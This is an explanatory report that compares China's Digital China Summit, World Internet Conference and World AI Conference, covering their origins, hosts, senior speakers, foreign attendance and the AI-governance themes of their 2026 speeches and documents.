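# The Digital China Summit compared with the World Internet Conference and the World AI Conference

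## The three forums and who runs them

China's government backs three large annual technology forums. The Digital China Summit, in the southeastern city of Fuzhou, promotes Digital China, the national strategy to digitise the economy, government and society. The World Internet Conference (WIC), whose main meeting is in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang province, deals with the rules of the internet. The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a trade show and policy meeting in Shanghai. In 2026 they took place in April, November and July respectively, and all three took up the governance of artificial intelligence. Readers of a Chinese statement on AI from one of them therefore need to know which audience the hosts had in mind, and the forums' origins are a first guide. The Digital China Summit began as a meeting for Chinese officials and companies, the WIC as an appeal to other countries about who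 should govern the internet, and the WAIC as Shanghai's bid for a new industry.

### Fuzhou

The Fuzhou summit goes back to a provincial project that Xi Jinping, now China's president and Communist Party leader, ran as governor of Fujian. Shortly before October 2000, he received a proposal for a "Digital Fujian". According to Xinhua's *Report explores origins of president's economic thought from a local perspective* (2023), Xi replied with a full page of instructions and headed the provincial group in charge of the work. The state news agency gives him the credit throughout. Dorman and Hemmings (2023), in *Digital China*, a study for the Pacific Forum research institute in Honolulu, describe a more modest start, in which Xi took the idea from a local academic and the project was an early experiment in e-government. Both accounts treat Digital Fujian as the origin of the national strategy.

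The first summit ran from 22 to 24 April 2018. *Digital China Summit to kick off in Fuzhou* (Ouyang, 2018) listed four hosts: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which does the government's economic planning; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; and the Fujian provincial government. Xi sent a letter, printed in China Electronics News (2018), in which he recalled his decision of 2000 and called for "informatisation", the official word for spreading information technology through the economy and the state, to drive new growth.

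In its official programme for the ninth edition, the Digital China Summit (2026) gives itself four purposes:

- to release policy on informatisation;
- to show the latest results of Digital China;
- to exchange theory and practice in e-government and the digital economy;
- to gather global forces behind the building of Digital China.

Zhuang Rongwen, then deputy head of the CAC, had described the first summit in much the same terms as the first three purposes. The fourth purpose includes foreigners, but as helpers in a Chinese programme. None of the purposes concerns rules for other countries.

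The National Data Administration (NDA), a host of the summit in 2026, did not exist in 2018. It was created in a government reorganisation in 2023, and its arrival explains a shift in who leads the summit. In March 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, sent the legislature a plan for the new agency. *Translation* (2023), by Stanford University's DigiChina project, gives the relevant part in English. The plan moved several duties to the NDA from the Party office that doubles as the CAC, including drafting the programme for Digital China, coordinating smart cities and promoting information sharing between departments. It moved others, including planning the digital economy, from the NDRC, to which the NDA answers. The official explanation was that data had become basic to development and national competitiveness, so the scattered duties for developing and sharing it belonged together. Data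 security arrangements were to stay broadly the same.

The summit's host list changed later. In April 2023 the CAC was still listed first and the new agency was absent, according to Xinhua's *China holds summit to boost digital development* (2023). Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration, its significance explained* (2023) dates the NDA's opening to 25 October 2023. By the next summit, in May 2024, the NDA was a co-host, and its head, Liu Liehong, presented the event to the press. Xinhua's *Annual summit on China's digital development to be held* (2024) quotes him calling it the first edition since the change in China's data system. The NDA most likely became a co-host because it now does the planning for the strategy the summit promotes.

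The Digital China Summit's hosts in 2026 were the NDRC, the NDA, the CAC, the industry ministry and Fujian province. All four founders were still hosts, but the CAC was now listed third instead of first. Other ministries' involvement varies from year to year. The science ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies co-hosted in 2024 but not in 2026.

The Digital China Summit's format suits its domestic purpose. On 29 April 2026 the opening ceremony and main forum together took two hours. Ministries, state companies and universities ran most of the remaining programme, in sessions for their own sectors. The housing ministry covered construction, the national railway covered railways and the grid operator covered energy. The CAC ran the session on digital government and, with the industry ministry, another on the development and governance of AI agents, which are software that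 carries out tasks with little supervision. The NDA's sessions covered data infrastructure and the digital economy, and one covered cooperation with Southeast Asia. Twelve ministries and agencies presented more than 30 policies, reports and standards, according to the Fujian Provincial People's Government (2026). Nearly 400 companies showed their technology, and Huawei and the three big state telecom operators each held their own conference.

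Fujian also has a commercial interest in the summit. In an English statement for the 2026 opening, the organisers credited the series with more than 3,000 digital projects in the province, worth over 2 trillion yuan (Digital China Summit, 2026). A year earlier, the summit's *Seven Years of Development* gave the same number of projects and a value of 1.8 trillion yuan. These are promotional totals, and they do not separate investment that the summit attracted from investment that would have come anyway. But they show that the province treats the event partly as an investment fair, which is not among the four official purposes.

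### Wuzhen

Xi Jinping mentioned Digital China at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, before the strategy had its own summit. The mention came in a passage on China's economic plans. China Daily's *Nation's digital push gaining speed, edge* (2025) counts the strategy's first ten years from that time, though both the speech and the conference were mostly about other subjects.

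The CAC was new when it and the Zhejiang provincial government held the first WIC, from 19 to 21 November 2014. According to *Event Wrap* (2014) by APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, the conference covered global internet governance, cybersecurity, the internet's role in development, and technological innovation. Pablo Hinojosa, APNIC's strategic engagement director and a panellist at the conference, described it in APNIC's *Wuzhen Summit* (2014) as a cross between a governance meeting, a Davos-style forum and a trade show, with mainly Chinese speakers. On his panel, he argued that too many people in developing countries had no part in decisions about the internet. The hosts could agree with him on this, but they drew a more state-centred conclusion.

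In his message to the 2014 meeting, Xi warned that the internet posed new challenges to state sovereignty (Beijing Review, 2014). He attended in person a year later and set out four principles for reforming global internet governance, the first of which was respect for cyber sovereignty (Xi, 2015).

Cyber sovereignty applies the United Nations Charter's principle of sovereign equality to the internet. Under this doctrine, each state may choose how to develop and regulate the internet within its borders and set its own public policies, and other states should not interfere. States should also take part in making international rules as equals, and none should seek "cyber hegemony". The rule against interference supports China's domestic controls, while the call for equal participation is aimed at governments that feel they had little say in how the internet came to work.

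The other three principles were peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. Under peace and security, Xi rejected double standards and any country's attempt to make itself safe at the expense of others. Under good order, he spoke of users' right to express themselves and the need for law and "ethical standards" online. He also wanted a "multilateral" system, which in diplomacy means one that governments negotiate among themselves. The usual alternative is a "multistakeholder" system, in which engineers, companies and civic groups share the decisions. Xi left room for such groups, but as participants in a process that starts from states.

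For its first eight years the WIC was an annual event with government hosts. On 12 July 2022 it became an international organisation with its headquarters in Beijing, and the Wuzhen Summit became that organisation's yearly meeting. Six bodies initiated the change, according to the World Internet Conference (2024):

- GSMA, the global trade association of mobile operators;
- CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team;
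- CNNIC, the China Internet Network Information Center;
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company;
- Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat;
- Zhijiang Lab, a Chinese research laboratory.

Five of the six are Chinese. The phrase "international organisation" can mislead, because the WIC's members are companies, associations, institutes and individuals, and it has no membership category for states. It began with about 100 members from 20 countries, according to China Daily's *President welcomes founding of World Internet Conference as international body* (2022), and later had 190 from around 40. A General Assembly meets every five years, a Council governs in between, and a Secretariat does the daily work.

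The official reason for the conversion was that other countries wanted more dialogue about cyberspace. Huang Kunming, then head of the Party's Publicity Department, gave this reason at the inaugural ceremony, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022). The regulator remained involved. In an October 2023 list of its leadership and advisers, the World Internet Conference (2023) names Zhuang Rongwen as chair. Zhuang, who had introduced the first Fuzhou summit to the press, was by then the minister in charge of the CAC. His vice-chair was Francis Gurry, a former head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright.

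The named host of the Wuzhen summit has changed, and the CAC's role behind it is less visible than in 2014. Xinhua's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会将于11月2日至5日举行* (2026), a notice of the summit's dates and programme, lists the WIC itself as the 2026 host, Zhejiang province as organiser, and two UN bodies and GSMA as supporters. The planned programme included 27 sub-forums, on subjects from robotics to cooperation between AI agents, along with an expo, a competition, awards and the release of research on the safety of advanced AI.

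### Shanghai

WAIC grew out of industrial policy. In July 2017 the central government issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Thome (2026) describes Shanghai's response in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. Within months the city had published its own measures for carrying out the plan, and in September 2018 the first WAIC opened. Shanghai's action plan for 2019 to 2021 listed the conference among its "hub-type innovation platforms", which were meant to draw innovation resources from around the world. The conference was one of the ways the city sought to attract companies, talent and money.

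Governance began as a minor theme of the conference. In his letter to the 2018 conference, Xi wrote that AI would raise new issues in law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries should explore them together. The subject gained a formal place in 2024, when the organisers began to pair the conference with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Since then the Shanghai event has been both a trade fair, at which over 1,100 companies exhibited in 2026, and a diplomatic meeting. *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*, an article from the Shanghai news outlet Sixth Tone, mentions both.

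WAIC remains an event and has no members. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), also headquartered in Shanghai, is a separate body and, unlike the WIC, an organisation of governments. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

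### Shared hosts

The forums' hosts overlap too much to assign Fuzhou to the data agency, Wuzhen to the internet regulator (the CAC) and Shanghai to the industry ministry. The CAC co-hosts Fuzhou, founded the Wuzhen conference and supplied the chair of the organisation that now runs it. Its part in Shanghai is harder to establish. Sixth Tone credits the founding of WAIC to the city and "multiple national ministries", which may include the CAC, while Thome names only the State Council and the industry ministry among the central backers. The industry ministry also co-hosts Fuzhou. Given this overlap, rivalry between ministries cannot by itself explain why the forums differ, and their stated purposes are a better guide to the audience each one serves.

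| | Digital China Summit | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen Summit | World AI Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | April 2018, Fuzhou | November 2014, Wuzhen | September 2018, Shanghai |
| Hosts | NDRC, NDA, CAC, industry ministry, Fujian province (2026) | WIC, with Zhejiang province as organiser (2026); CAC and Zhejiang in 2014 | Shanghai city government and several national ministries (at founding) |
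| Legal form | Annual government event | Annual meeting of a Beijing-based membership organisation, without member states | Annual event, paired since 2024 with a governance meeting; WAICO is legally separate |
| Stated purpose | Release policy, show results, exchange practice, gather global support for Digital China | Dialogue on the development and governance of the global internet | Connect AI companies, researchers and developers; since 2024 also global dialogue on AI |
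| 2026 dates | 29–30 April | 2–5 November | 17–20 July |
| 2026 theme | Faster innovation in digital and intelligent technology, and deeper building of Digital China | Open source, openness and shared building of a common future in cyberspace | "Intelligent Partners, Co-Creating the Future" |

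## Who speaks and who attends

Writers commonly describe the Fuzhou summit as domestic and the Wuzhen and Shanghai forums as international. The forums' stated purposes fit that description, and their speaker lists and attendance records, which are better evidence, mostly do too. However, Fuzhou attracts Chinese leaders of nearly the same rank as Wuzhen does, and Chinese speakers still fill most of the program at the two international forums.

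### The most senior Chinese speaker

The Communist Party's Politburo has about two dozen members, seven of whom form its Standing Committee. Their time is scarce, so when one of the seven opens a conference, that is evidence that the leadership considers it a priority. The speaker's rank is only weak evidence of who attends, because the same vice-premier can address provincial officials in one city and foreign ministers in another.

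The table names the most senior Chinese leader at each forum. An asterisk marks a leader who was on the Standing Committee at the time, and a dash means the speaker's name is not established.

| Year | Fuzhou | Wuzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | not yet founded | Li Keqiang*; message from Xi | not yet founded |
| 2015 | not yet founded | Xi Jinping* in person | not yet founded |
| 2016 | not yet founded | Liu Yunshan*; video from Xi | not yet founded |
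| 2017 | not yet founded | Wang Huning*; letter from Xi | not yet founded |
| 2018 | —; letter from Xi | Huang Kunming; letter from Xi | —; letter from Xi |
| 2019 | — | Huang Kunming; letter from Xi | — |
| 2020 | — | —; letter from Xi | — |
| 2021 | — | Liu He, by video; letter from Xi | — |
| 2022 | — | Li Shulei; letter from Xi | — |
| 2023 | Li Shulei | Li Shulei; video from Xi | — |
| 2024 | — | Ding Xuexiang*; video from Xi | — |
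| 2025 | Zhang Guoqing | Li Shulei | Li Qiang* |
| 2026 | Ding Xuexiang* | Li Qiang* | Xi Jinping* in person |

Wuzhen has the longest record, but the rank of its most senior guests has varied. A member of the Politburo Standing Committee attended each of its first four editions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reasserts its right to manage the internet its own way*. Li Keqiang, then premier, attended in 2014 and Xi in 2015, followed by two successive chiefs of Party ideology, Liu Yunshan and Wang Huning. In 2018 the Party's publicity chief, Huang Kunming, gave the keynote. He sat on the Politburo but not on its Standing Committee. The newspaper called this an apparent downgrading and noted that Xi and other leaders attended a competing event, a new import fair in Shanghai.

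Huang read out Xi's letter again in 2019 (Gong, *President Xi sends congratulatory letter to 6th World Internet Conference*, 2019) and also gave the keynote, according to China's State Council. *China Assumes a Leadership Position within the Digital Economy* (2021), by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), reports that Liu He, a vice-premier, read the letter in 2021 and spoke by video. Li Shulei, the next head of the Publicity Department, gave the 2022 keynote, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official calls for jointly creating bright digital future* (2022), and spoke again in 2023.

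Since then the speaker's rank has changed every year. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier on the Standing Committee, spoke in 2024 (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier calls for global joint efforts to build digital future*, 2024). Li Shulei returned in 2025 (Wang, *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens in east China*, 2025), and Li Qiang, the premier, spoke in 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances*, 2026). Of the 12 Wuzhen meetings with a known senior speaker, six had a Standing Committee member. Because the rank varies so much, the choice of speaker in 2025 was weak evidence that Wuzhen was in decline.

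Until recently, Xi contributed to Wuzhen more steadily. He attended in 2015 and sent a message, letter or video to every other edition from 2014 to 2024. He did so even in the pandemic year, when the event shrank to an "Internet Development Forum", according to Xinhua's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Internet Conference* (2020). WIPO's *Embracing a People-Centered and AI-for-Good Digital Future* summarises his 2024 video.

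Official accounts of the next two openings mention no such message from Xi. WIPO's *Director General Daren Tang Extended Congratulations via Video* (2025) names the speakers at the 2025 ceremony, including the company heads, but mentions no message from him. Yet that summit marked ten years since he had proposed a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", which the conference still uses as its slogan. Wu and Shang's official Chinese report on the 2026 opening, *李强出席2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式并发表主旨演讲* (2026), mentions Xi only as the author of that idea. State media would hardly leave out a letter from him, so he very probably sent none in either year.

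Xi has given the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou less attention than Wuzhen, but its speakers have been of comparable rank despite its domestic audience. He sent it two letters over its first eight editions. In 2023 Li Shulei spoke at both events, but Wuzhen also had a video from Xi. In 2025 Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke in Fuzhou and Li Shulei in Wuzhen, both Politburo members from outside the Standing Committee. Ding Xuexiang, who had opened Wuzhen in 2024, appeared in Fuzhou in April 2026, giving the summit a higher-ranking speaker than Wuzhen had had five months before.

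The speakers' portfolios may be more revealing than their ranks. The Party's head of publicity spoke at Fuzhou in 2023, and vice-premiers spoke in 2025 and 2026. Between those dates, the NDA joined the hosts and the internet regulator moved down the list of hosts. The choice of speakers therefore fits a summit that has moved towards economic planning, though three known speakers are too few to prove it. At Wuzhen, publicity and ideology chiefs have given the main speech more often than premiers and vice-premiers. Li Shulei was there in 2026 too, but the official report mentions him in only one line at the end.

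The clearest change in the table is the rising rank of Shanghai's speakers, though the gaps before 2025 make it hard to say when this began. By 2025 the premier was speaking there, in a year when neither of the other forums had a Standing Committee member. CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) confirms that Xi attended the opening on 17 July 2026 and gave the keynote. Thome notes that it was his first appearance at the conference. It was then in its ninth year, whereas he had gone to Wuzhen in its second.

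All three forums had a Standing Committee member in 2026, and both Fuzhou and Wuzhen had a more senior speaker than in 2025, so Shanghai did not rise at their expense. The most likely common cause is the leadership's greater interest in AI, which was a topic at all three. Shanghai still drew the most senior leader, Xi, who ranks first in the Party. The premier went to Wuzhen and a vice-premier to Fuzhou.

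### Guests at Wuzhen and Shanghai

About 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions attended the Wuzhen Summit in 2026, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). "Regions" covers places such as Hong Kong that Beijing does not count as countries. Xinhua's report on Li Qiang's speech gives the same figure for the opening ceremony alone, so it is unclear whether 1,800 is the total for the whole summit. Neither report separates Chinese guests from foreign ones, so a large majority could be Chinese even with 138 countries and regions represented.

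Earlier figures show how attendance has changed, if the organisers have counted in roughly the same way each year. In 2019 the WIC had more than 1,500 delegates from 83 countries and regions, according to China Daily (2019). For 2023, WIPO's *Digital Innovation as a Catalyst for Green Development* (2023) gives over 1,800 guests from 126 countries, and for 2025 Xinhua (2025) gives more than 1,600 from over 130. Between 2019 and 2026 the number of guests grew by about a fifth, while the number of countries and regions they came from grew by two-thirds.

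Senior foreign guests included Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, who spoke at the 2026 opening, and Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, who addressed the summit. Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries attended a separate meeting on AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). That figure is a better guide than 138 to how many governments sent someone with authority.

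The speakers at Wuzhen are also more heavily Chinese than the list of countries suggests, and the conference presents Chinese companies to foreigners as well as holding a dialogue with them. WIPO names six people who gave speeches at the 2025 opening ceremony. Four were Chinese: the Party secretary of Zhejiang province, the heads of Alibaba and the online retailer JD.com, and Li Shulei. The other two were the education minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and John Hoffman, chief executive of the mobile operators' association GSMA. WIPO's director general sent a video. At the main forum the same day, six Chinese technology companies, among them the AI developer DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, had their own session.

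Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The organisers also reported that about 80 countries and organisations were represented at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. They counted 1,568 experts at the conference, of whom 432, a little over a quarter, were foreign guest speakers. Eleven of the experts held a Turing Award, a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal.

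Wuzhen's 138 and Shanghai's 102 are counted differently, so they do not show which event was more international. Wuzhen's figure covers the origins of all its guests, so a single engineer can add a country to the total. Shanghai's covers only official representatives, a stricter standard, although it mixes countries with organisations such as UN agencies. The closest comparison is between the two governance meetings, with about 80 countries and organisations in Shanghai and ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries in Wuzhen, although Shanghai's figure has no minimum rank. However, WAICO's founding members signed their agreement in Shanghai that week, and signing an agreement commits a government more than attending a forum does. On this evidence, Shanghai was the stronger diplomatic event in 2026.

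WAIC's online figures are more doubtful. The conference reported an audience of around 253 million in 2020 and over 2 billion, about a quarter of the world's population, by 2024. Thome reads this as a sign that the conference's international outreach is working. But the 2024 figure is almost certainly a count of views of clips and streams, many by the same people, and it isn't broken down by country, so it is poor evidence of a foreign audience.

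### Foreigners at Fuzhou

The official programme for the 2026 Fuzhou summit describes 53 sessions in detail: 33 sub-forums, five special meetings and 15 exchanges or seminars. The count excludes the opening ceremony, company conferences, competitions and smaller side events. One of the 53 sessions names a foreign partner, the sub-forum on digital cooperation between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

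Two more sessions had a cross-border subject. Renmin University in Beijing held one on AI and "foreign-related" law, the Chinese term for legal matters that involve other countries. A data company and the China Computer Federation, a professional society, held the other, on moving data across borders. A fourth session concerned cooperation between Fujian and Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own legal system. On the widest reading, four of the 53 sessions, or under 8 per cent, had a cross-border subject. The rest covered subjects such as health insurance, sport, weather forecasting and the Party's anti-corruption work. All 53 had Chinese hosts.

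The programme lists hosts, not individual speakers, so a foreign engineer may well have spoken in a session on a topic such as smart energy. The count therefore measures what the summit was about, but gives only a minimum for the number of foreigners present.

The ASEAN session shows who such guests tend to be. On 28 April, the day before the formal opening, it brought together 100 representatives of international organisations and of government, business and universities from China and ASEAN countries. The National Data Administration's *Sub-Forum on China-ASEAN Digital Transformation Cooperation Concludes* (2026) names three foreign speakers, from the Malaysian, Indonesian and Vietnamese embassies in China. Two had the title of minister, which at an embassy is a rank below ambassador rather than a cabinet post. Officials from the data agencies of four Chinese provinces also described their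 work.

In July 2022 a delegation of 21 diplomats attended the fifth summit, including the ambassadors to China of Jordan, Algeria and Venezuela, according to the Fujian Provincial Government. The province's deputy Party secretary met them and spoke of practical cooperation in the digital economy. In both 2022 and 2026, the foreign officials on record were already posted to China, while Wuzhen was able to bring a deputy prime minister from Madrid. The 2026 programme gives little reason to think that international participation in Fuzhou is more than marginal.

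Fujian can attract a foreign audience. In July 2025 the provincial government and the WIC held a forum in Quanzhou, an old trading port in the province, on the "Digital Silk Road", China's programme of digital projects abroad. More than 600 participants came from 49 countries and regions and 13 international organisations, according to China Daily's *China Eyes Enhancing Digital Partnership* (2025). The Fuzhou summit's domestic character is therefore not due to foreigners being unwilling to visit Fujian. For an international subject, the province worked with the WIC, which had the foreign members and contacts, while the Digital China Summit kept its own programme.

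### Which Western guests stopped coming

Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google, Wuzhen's best-known American guests, appeared on stage in 2017. The South China Morning Post reported that the 2018 schedule had few Americans of that standing. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon sent vice-presidents or regional heads, and only Microsoft's Harry Shum was due to speak at a session. The guest of honour was Steve Mollenkopf, chief executive of the chip designer Qualcomm.

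American chief executives continued to attend after that. The South China Morning Post (2022) reported that the heads of IBM, Intel and Cisco attended in 2022, and IBM's Arvind Krishna was among the guests again in 2023, according to WIPO. These companies sell chips, network equipment and business computing to China. Google and Facebook, whose services China blocks, had less to gain from attending. This explanation doesn't fit Apple well, since it sells many phones in China.

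More recent American links with Wuzhen are looser. In 2025 Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, spoke at the main forum, according to China Daily (2025), and Microsoft's coding assistant GitHub Copilot won one of the conference's technology awards. IBM and the chip designer AMD were among 15 companies that received the conference's Distinguished Contribution Award in 2026. These awards are evidence that the organisers want American companies associated with the event, but they do not establish that senior executives from those companies attended.

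Shanghai lost its famous Western guests later. Thome's list of past participants includes the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Elon Musk, who debated Alibaba's founder Jack Ma at the 2019 conference. Schmidt attended as recently as 2025. None of them attended in 2026, and Thome sees a decline in American representation. But Kissinger died in 2023 and Hinton is British-Canadian, so their absence is not evidence of that decline. One year without Musk and Schmidt is also weak evidence of a trend, as Wuzhen's changing speakers show.

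The most prominent foreign speaker in Shanghai in 2026 was António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who gave an opening address. His presence and the WAICO signing suggest that the conference now depends less on celebrity executives and more on governments and international bodies. The speakers' list included 432 foreigners, but the number of Americans is unclear from the published total, which is not broken down by nationality.

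## What the 2026 speeches and documents say about AI governance

Three Chinese leaders spoke about AI at the forums in 2026: Ding Xuexiang in Fuzhou in April, Xi Jinping in Shanghai in July and Li Qiang in Wuzhen in November. The WIC also issued an initiative on open AI at Wuzhen. These texts all came from one government in the first year of one five-year plan, so much of the difference between them is probably due to their audiences. But the speakers' different jobs and the advances in AI between April and November may also have contributed.

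The 2024 keynotes at Fuzhou and Wuzhen allow a comparison of the same speaker, since Ding gave both. His subject changed with the audience. In May, he told the Fuzhou audience that innovation in science and technology should steer the digital economy, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier highlights high-quality development of digital economy* (2024). In Wuzhen in November, he asked the international community to work together on the digital divide and cybersecurity threats, Xinhua reported.

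### The order of the points

The table gives the main points of the 2026 texts in their original order.

| | Ding, Fuzhou, 29 April | Xi, Shanghai, 17 July | Li, Wuzhen, 3 November | WIC initiative, Wuzhen, 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-reliance | Openness and innovation | Innovation, including open source | Openness and development |
| 2 | Application | Risk awareness and control | Trust and control | Security and trustworthiness |
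| 3 | A joint innovation ecosystem | Exchange between civilisations | Sharing the benefits | Dialogue and governance |
| 4 | Open cooperation | Global governance | Dialogue and multilateral governance | Mutual benefit and inclusiveness |
| 5 | Safety and control | | | |

Ding spoke mainly about China's own industry, judging by Xinhua's short summary of his speech, *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026). He wanted the AI sector to innovate independently, so that it could withstand outside pressure or "attempts at suppression", and to develop through use, especially in the "real economy" (the production of goods and services, as opposed to finance). He also wanted companies along the AI supply chain to coordinate more closely. He said China should cooperate with other countries on computing power, data and talent, and carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative,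 an earlier set of proposals by Xi. Last, he addressed safety and called for stronger regulation. The trade publication 数据猿 (2026), in *拆解数字中国峰会*, put registration at 24,000 guests, three-quarters of them from companies. For that audience, most of the speech was guidance on what the government wanted them to do.

Xi addressed all countries. The full English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), begins with open source and the spread of AI through industry, then turns to risk. His third point was that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures. This resembles the argument for cyber sovereignty, applied to culture. Fourth, he called for an important role for the United Nations, closer alignment of rules and technical standards, and help for the Global South, to avoid a "new historical injustice". Xinhua's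 summary of Ding's speech contains nothing on culture or the UN.

Li had the broadest subject, the internet and AI together. Much of his full speech is about ordinary people's worries, including machines that replace workers, algorithms that trap them in a system built only for efficiency, and companies that use customers' data against them. He also noted that more than 2 billion people are still offline. His four proposals followed from these concerns.

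The WIC released its Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence the next day, with 18 proposals under four headings. The best account of its content is a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, which the financial news site 金融界 carried as *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026). The WIC's premise is that few countries and companies can develop large foundation models because computing power, data and talent are so concentrated. It therefore wants countries to build shared pools of computing power and high-quality datasets, set up a seed fund for open source, and help developing countries adapt open models to local needs.

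The order in which a speaker lists points is weak evidence of their priority. State media sometimes treat it as meaningful. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之一* (张, 周 and 邵, 2026), a Xinhua commentary, points out that openness came first in Xi's list. But Xinhua's headline on Ding's speech used his first and fourth points and left out the second and third. A speaker may also leave safety until last because it makes a natural ending. All the speakers mentioned both safety and cooperation, so their wording and the actions they proposed matter more than the order.

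### Human control of AI

All three leaders raised human control of AI in similar words. Ding wanted AI to serve humanity and remain under its control, and proposed stronger regulation to achieve this. Xi wanted AI "always under human control" too, but he listed more measures: laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, apparently separating faults in the technology from harm that follows from its use.

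Li asked how people could keep technology under human control and still preserve what makes them human. However humanlike AI becomes, he said, people must remain in charge and machines must remain their "trusted tool", a phrase Xi had also used. His answer included closer security cooperation between countries. The second heading of the WIC's initiative addresses similar concerns, but in terms of security and trustworthiness.

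The Chinese texts of Xi's and Li's speeches also use a stronger term, 失控 ("loss of control"). Near the end of *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. The English summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes his demand for human control but omits this sentence.

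The official English translation of the full speech includes the phrase "forestall loss of control". The ministry's shortened version omits it, most likely for length, since almost all of the closing passage containing the phrase was cut. The omission does not show that Beijing gave foreigners a milder message than it gave Chinese readers.

Li used the term "loss of control" twice. He described a fear that innovation could run out of control if technology overrode human values, and he later called on countries to prevent technology from running out of control or being abused. The official Chinese summary by Wu and Shang omits both statements, as well as his call for open source, which was part of the summit's theme. Since an official summary can omit even that, the absence of "loss of control" from Xinhua's much shorter account of Ding's speech is almost no evidence that Ding avoided the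 term.

Neither Xi nor Li defined loss of control, and foreign analysts disagree about what Xi meant by it. The most specific text on the subject is the Shanghai conference's official statement, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). It has 15 points, three of which bear directly on control:

- Point 7 repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, and adds that governments should manage AI by category and level of risk.
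- Point 8 concerns frontier AI, the most advanced models, and the threat it may pose to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The world's leading AI companies should develop models with prudence, build in guardrails and deploy them safely.
- Point 9 covers AI agents, which should have clear limits on what they may decide and do, along with systems to trace their behaviour and give warning of risks.

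These points go further than anything in the accounts of Ding's speech, but they are only weak evidence of what the foreign delegates thought. CCTV's *2026世界人工智能大会推动AI全球治理从倡议驶向行动* (2026) dates the statement's release to the afternoon of 17 July. The conference had opened only that morning, so the hosts must have drafted most of the text in advance. The statement is best read as China's position, worded in a way that China expected its guests to accept.

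The aim of human control changes little between the forums, but who has to act differs. In Fuzhou the task fell to Chinese regulators. In Shanghai it fell to governments everywhere and to the companies with the strongest models, many of which are American. In Wuzhen Li presented it as a matter of cooperation between states.

### Self-reliance and openness

Fuzhou differs more clearly from the other two forums on self-reliance and openness. In Xinhua's summary of Ding's speech, self-reliance came first and openness fourth. Xi and Li both put openness in their first point, and neither full text mentions self-reliance. That absence is stronger evidence of a difference than the order of points, because the order of Ding's points comes from a summary.

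The Chinese government can want its own chips and models at home and still encourage other countries to use Chinese open-source software without contradicting itself. The three leaders also seem to have had the same grievance in mind, most likely American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. Ding said outside pressure was a reason for Chinese companies to build their own technology. Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to countries that put their own security above that of others. Li repeated the objection to overstretching and warned against a "digital iron curtain". For a domestic audience the restrictions are a reason to work harder, while for a foreign one they are unfair treatment that other countries might also suffer.

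Openness also means different things in different places. For Ding, it meant cooperation on computing power, data and talent, all of which Chinese companies need. The WIC's initiative lists the same three as resources that poorer countries lack. In Shanghai and Wuzhen, openness mostly meant open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

China has a commercial interest in this kind of openness. Its open-source models have had more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026), a report on the Wuzhen summit in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报). Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told the summit that only open source could make AI widely available. Alibaba has released more than 470 open models and counts over 4 billion downloads. Xinhua gave the example of Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, who used Alibaba's Qwen model to build a system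 that advises farmers in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise. The example supports the argument that open models help developing countries, and also shows how a Chinese company gains users there.

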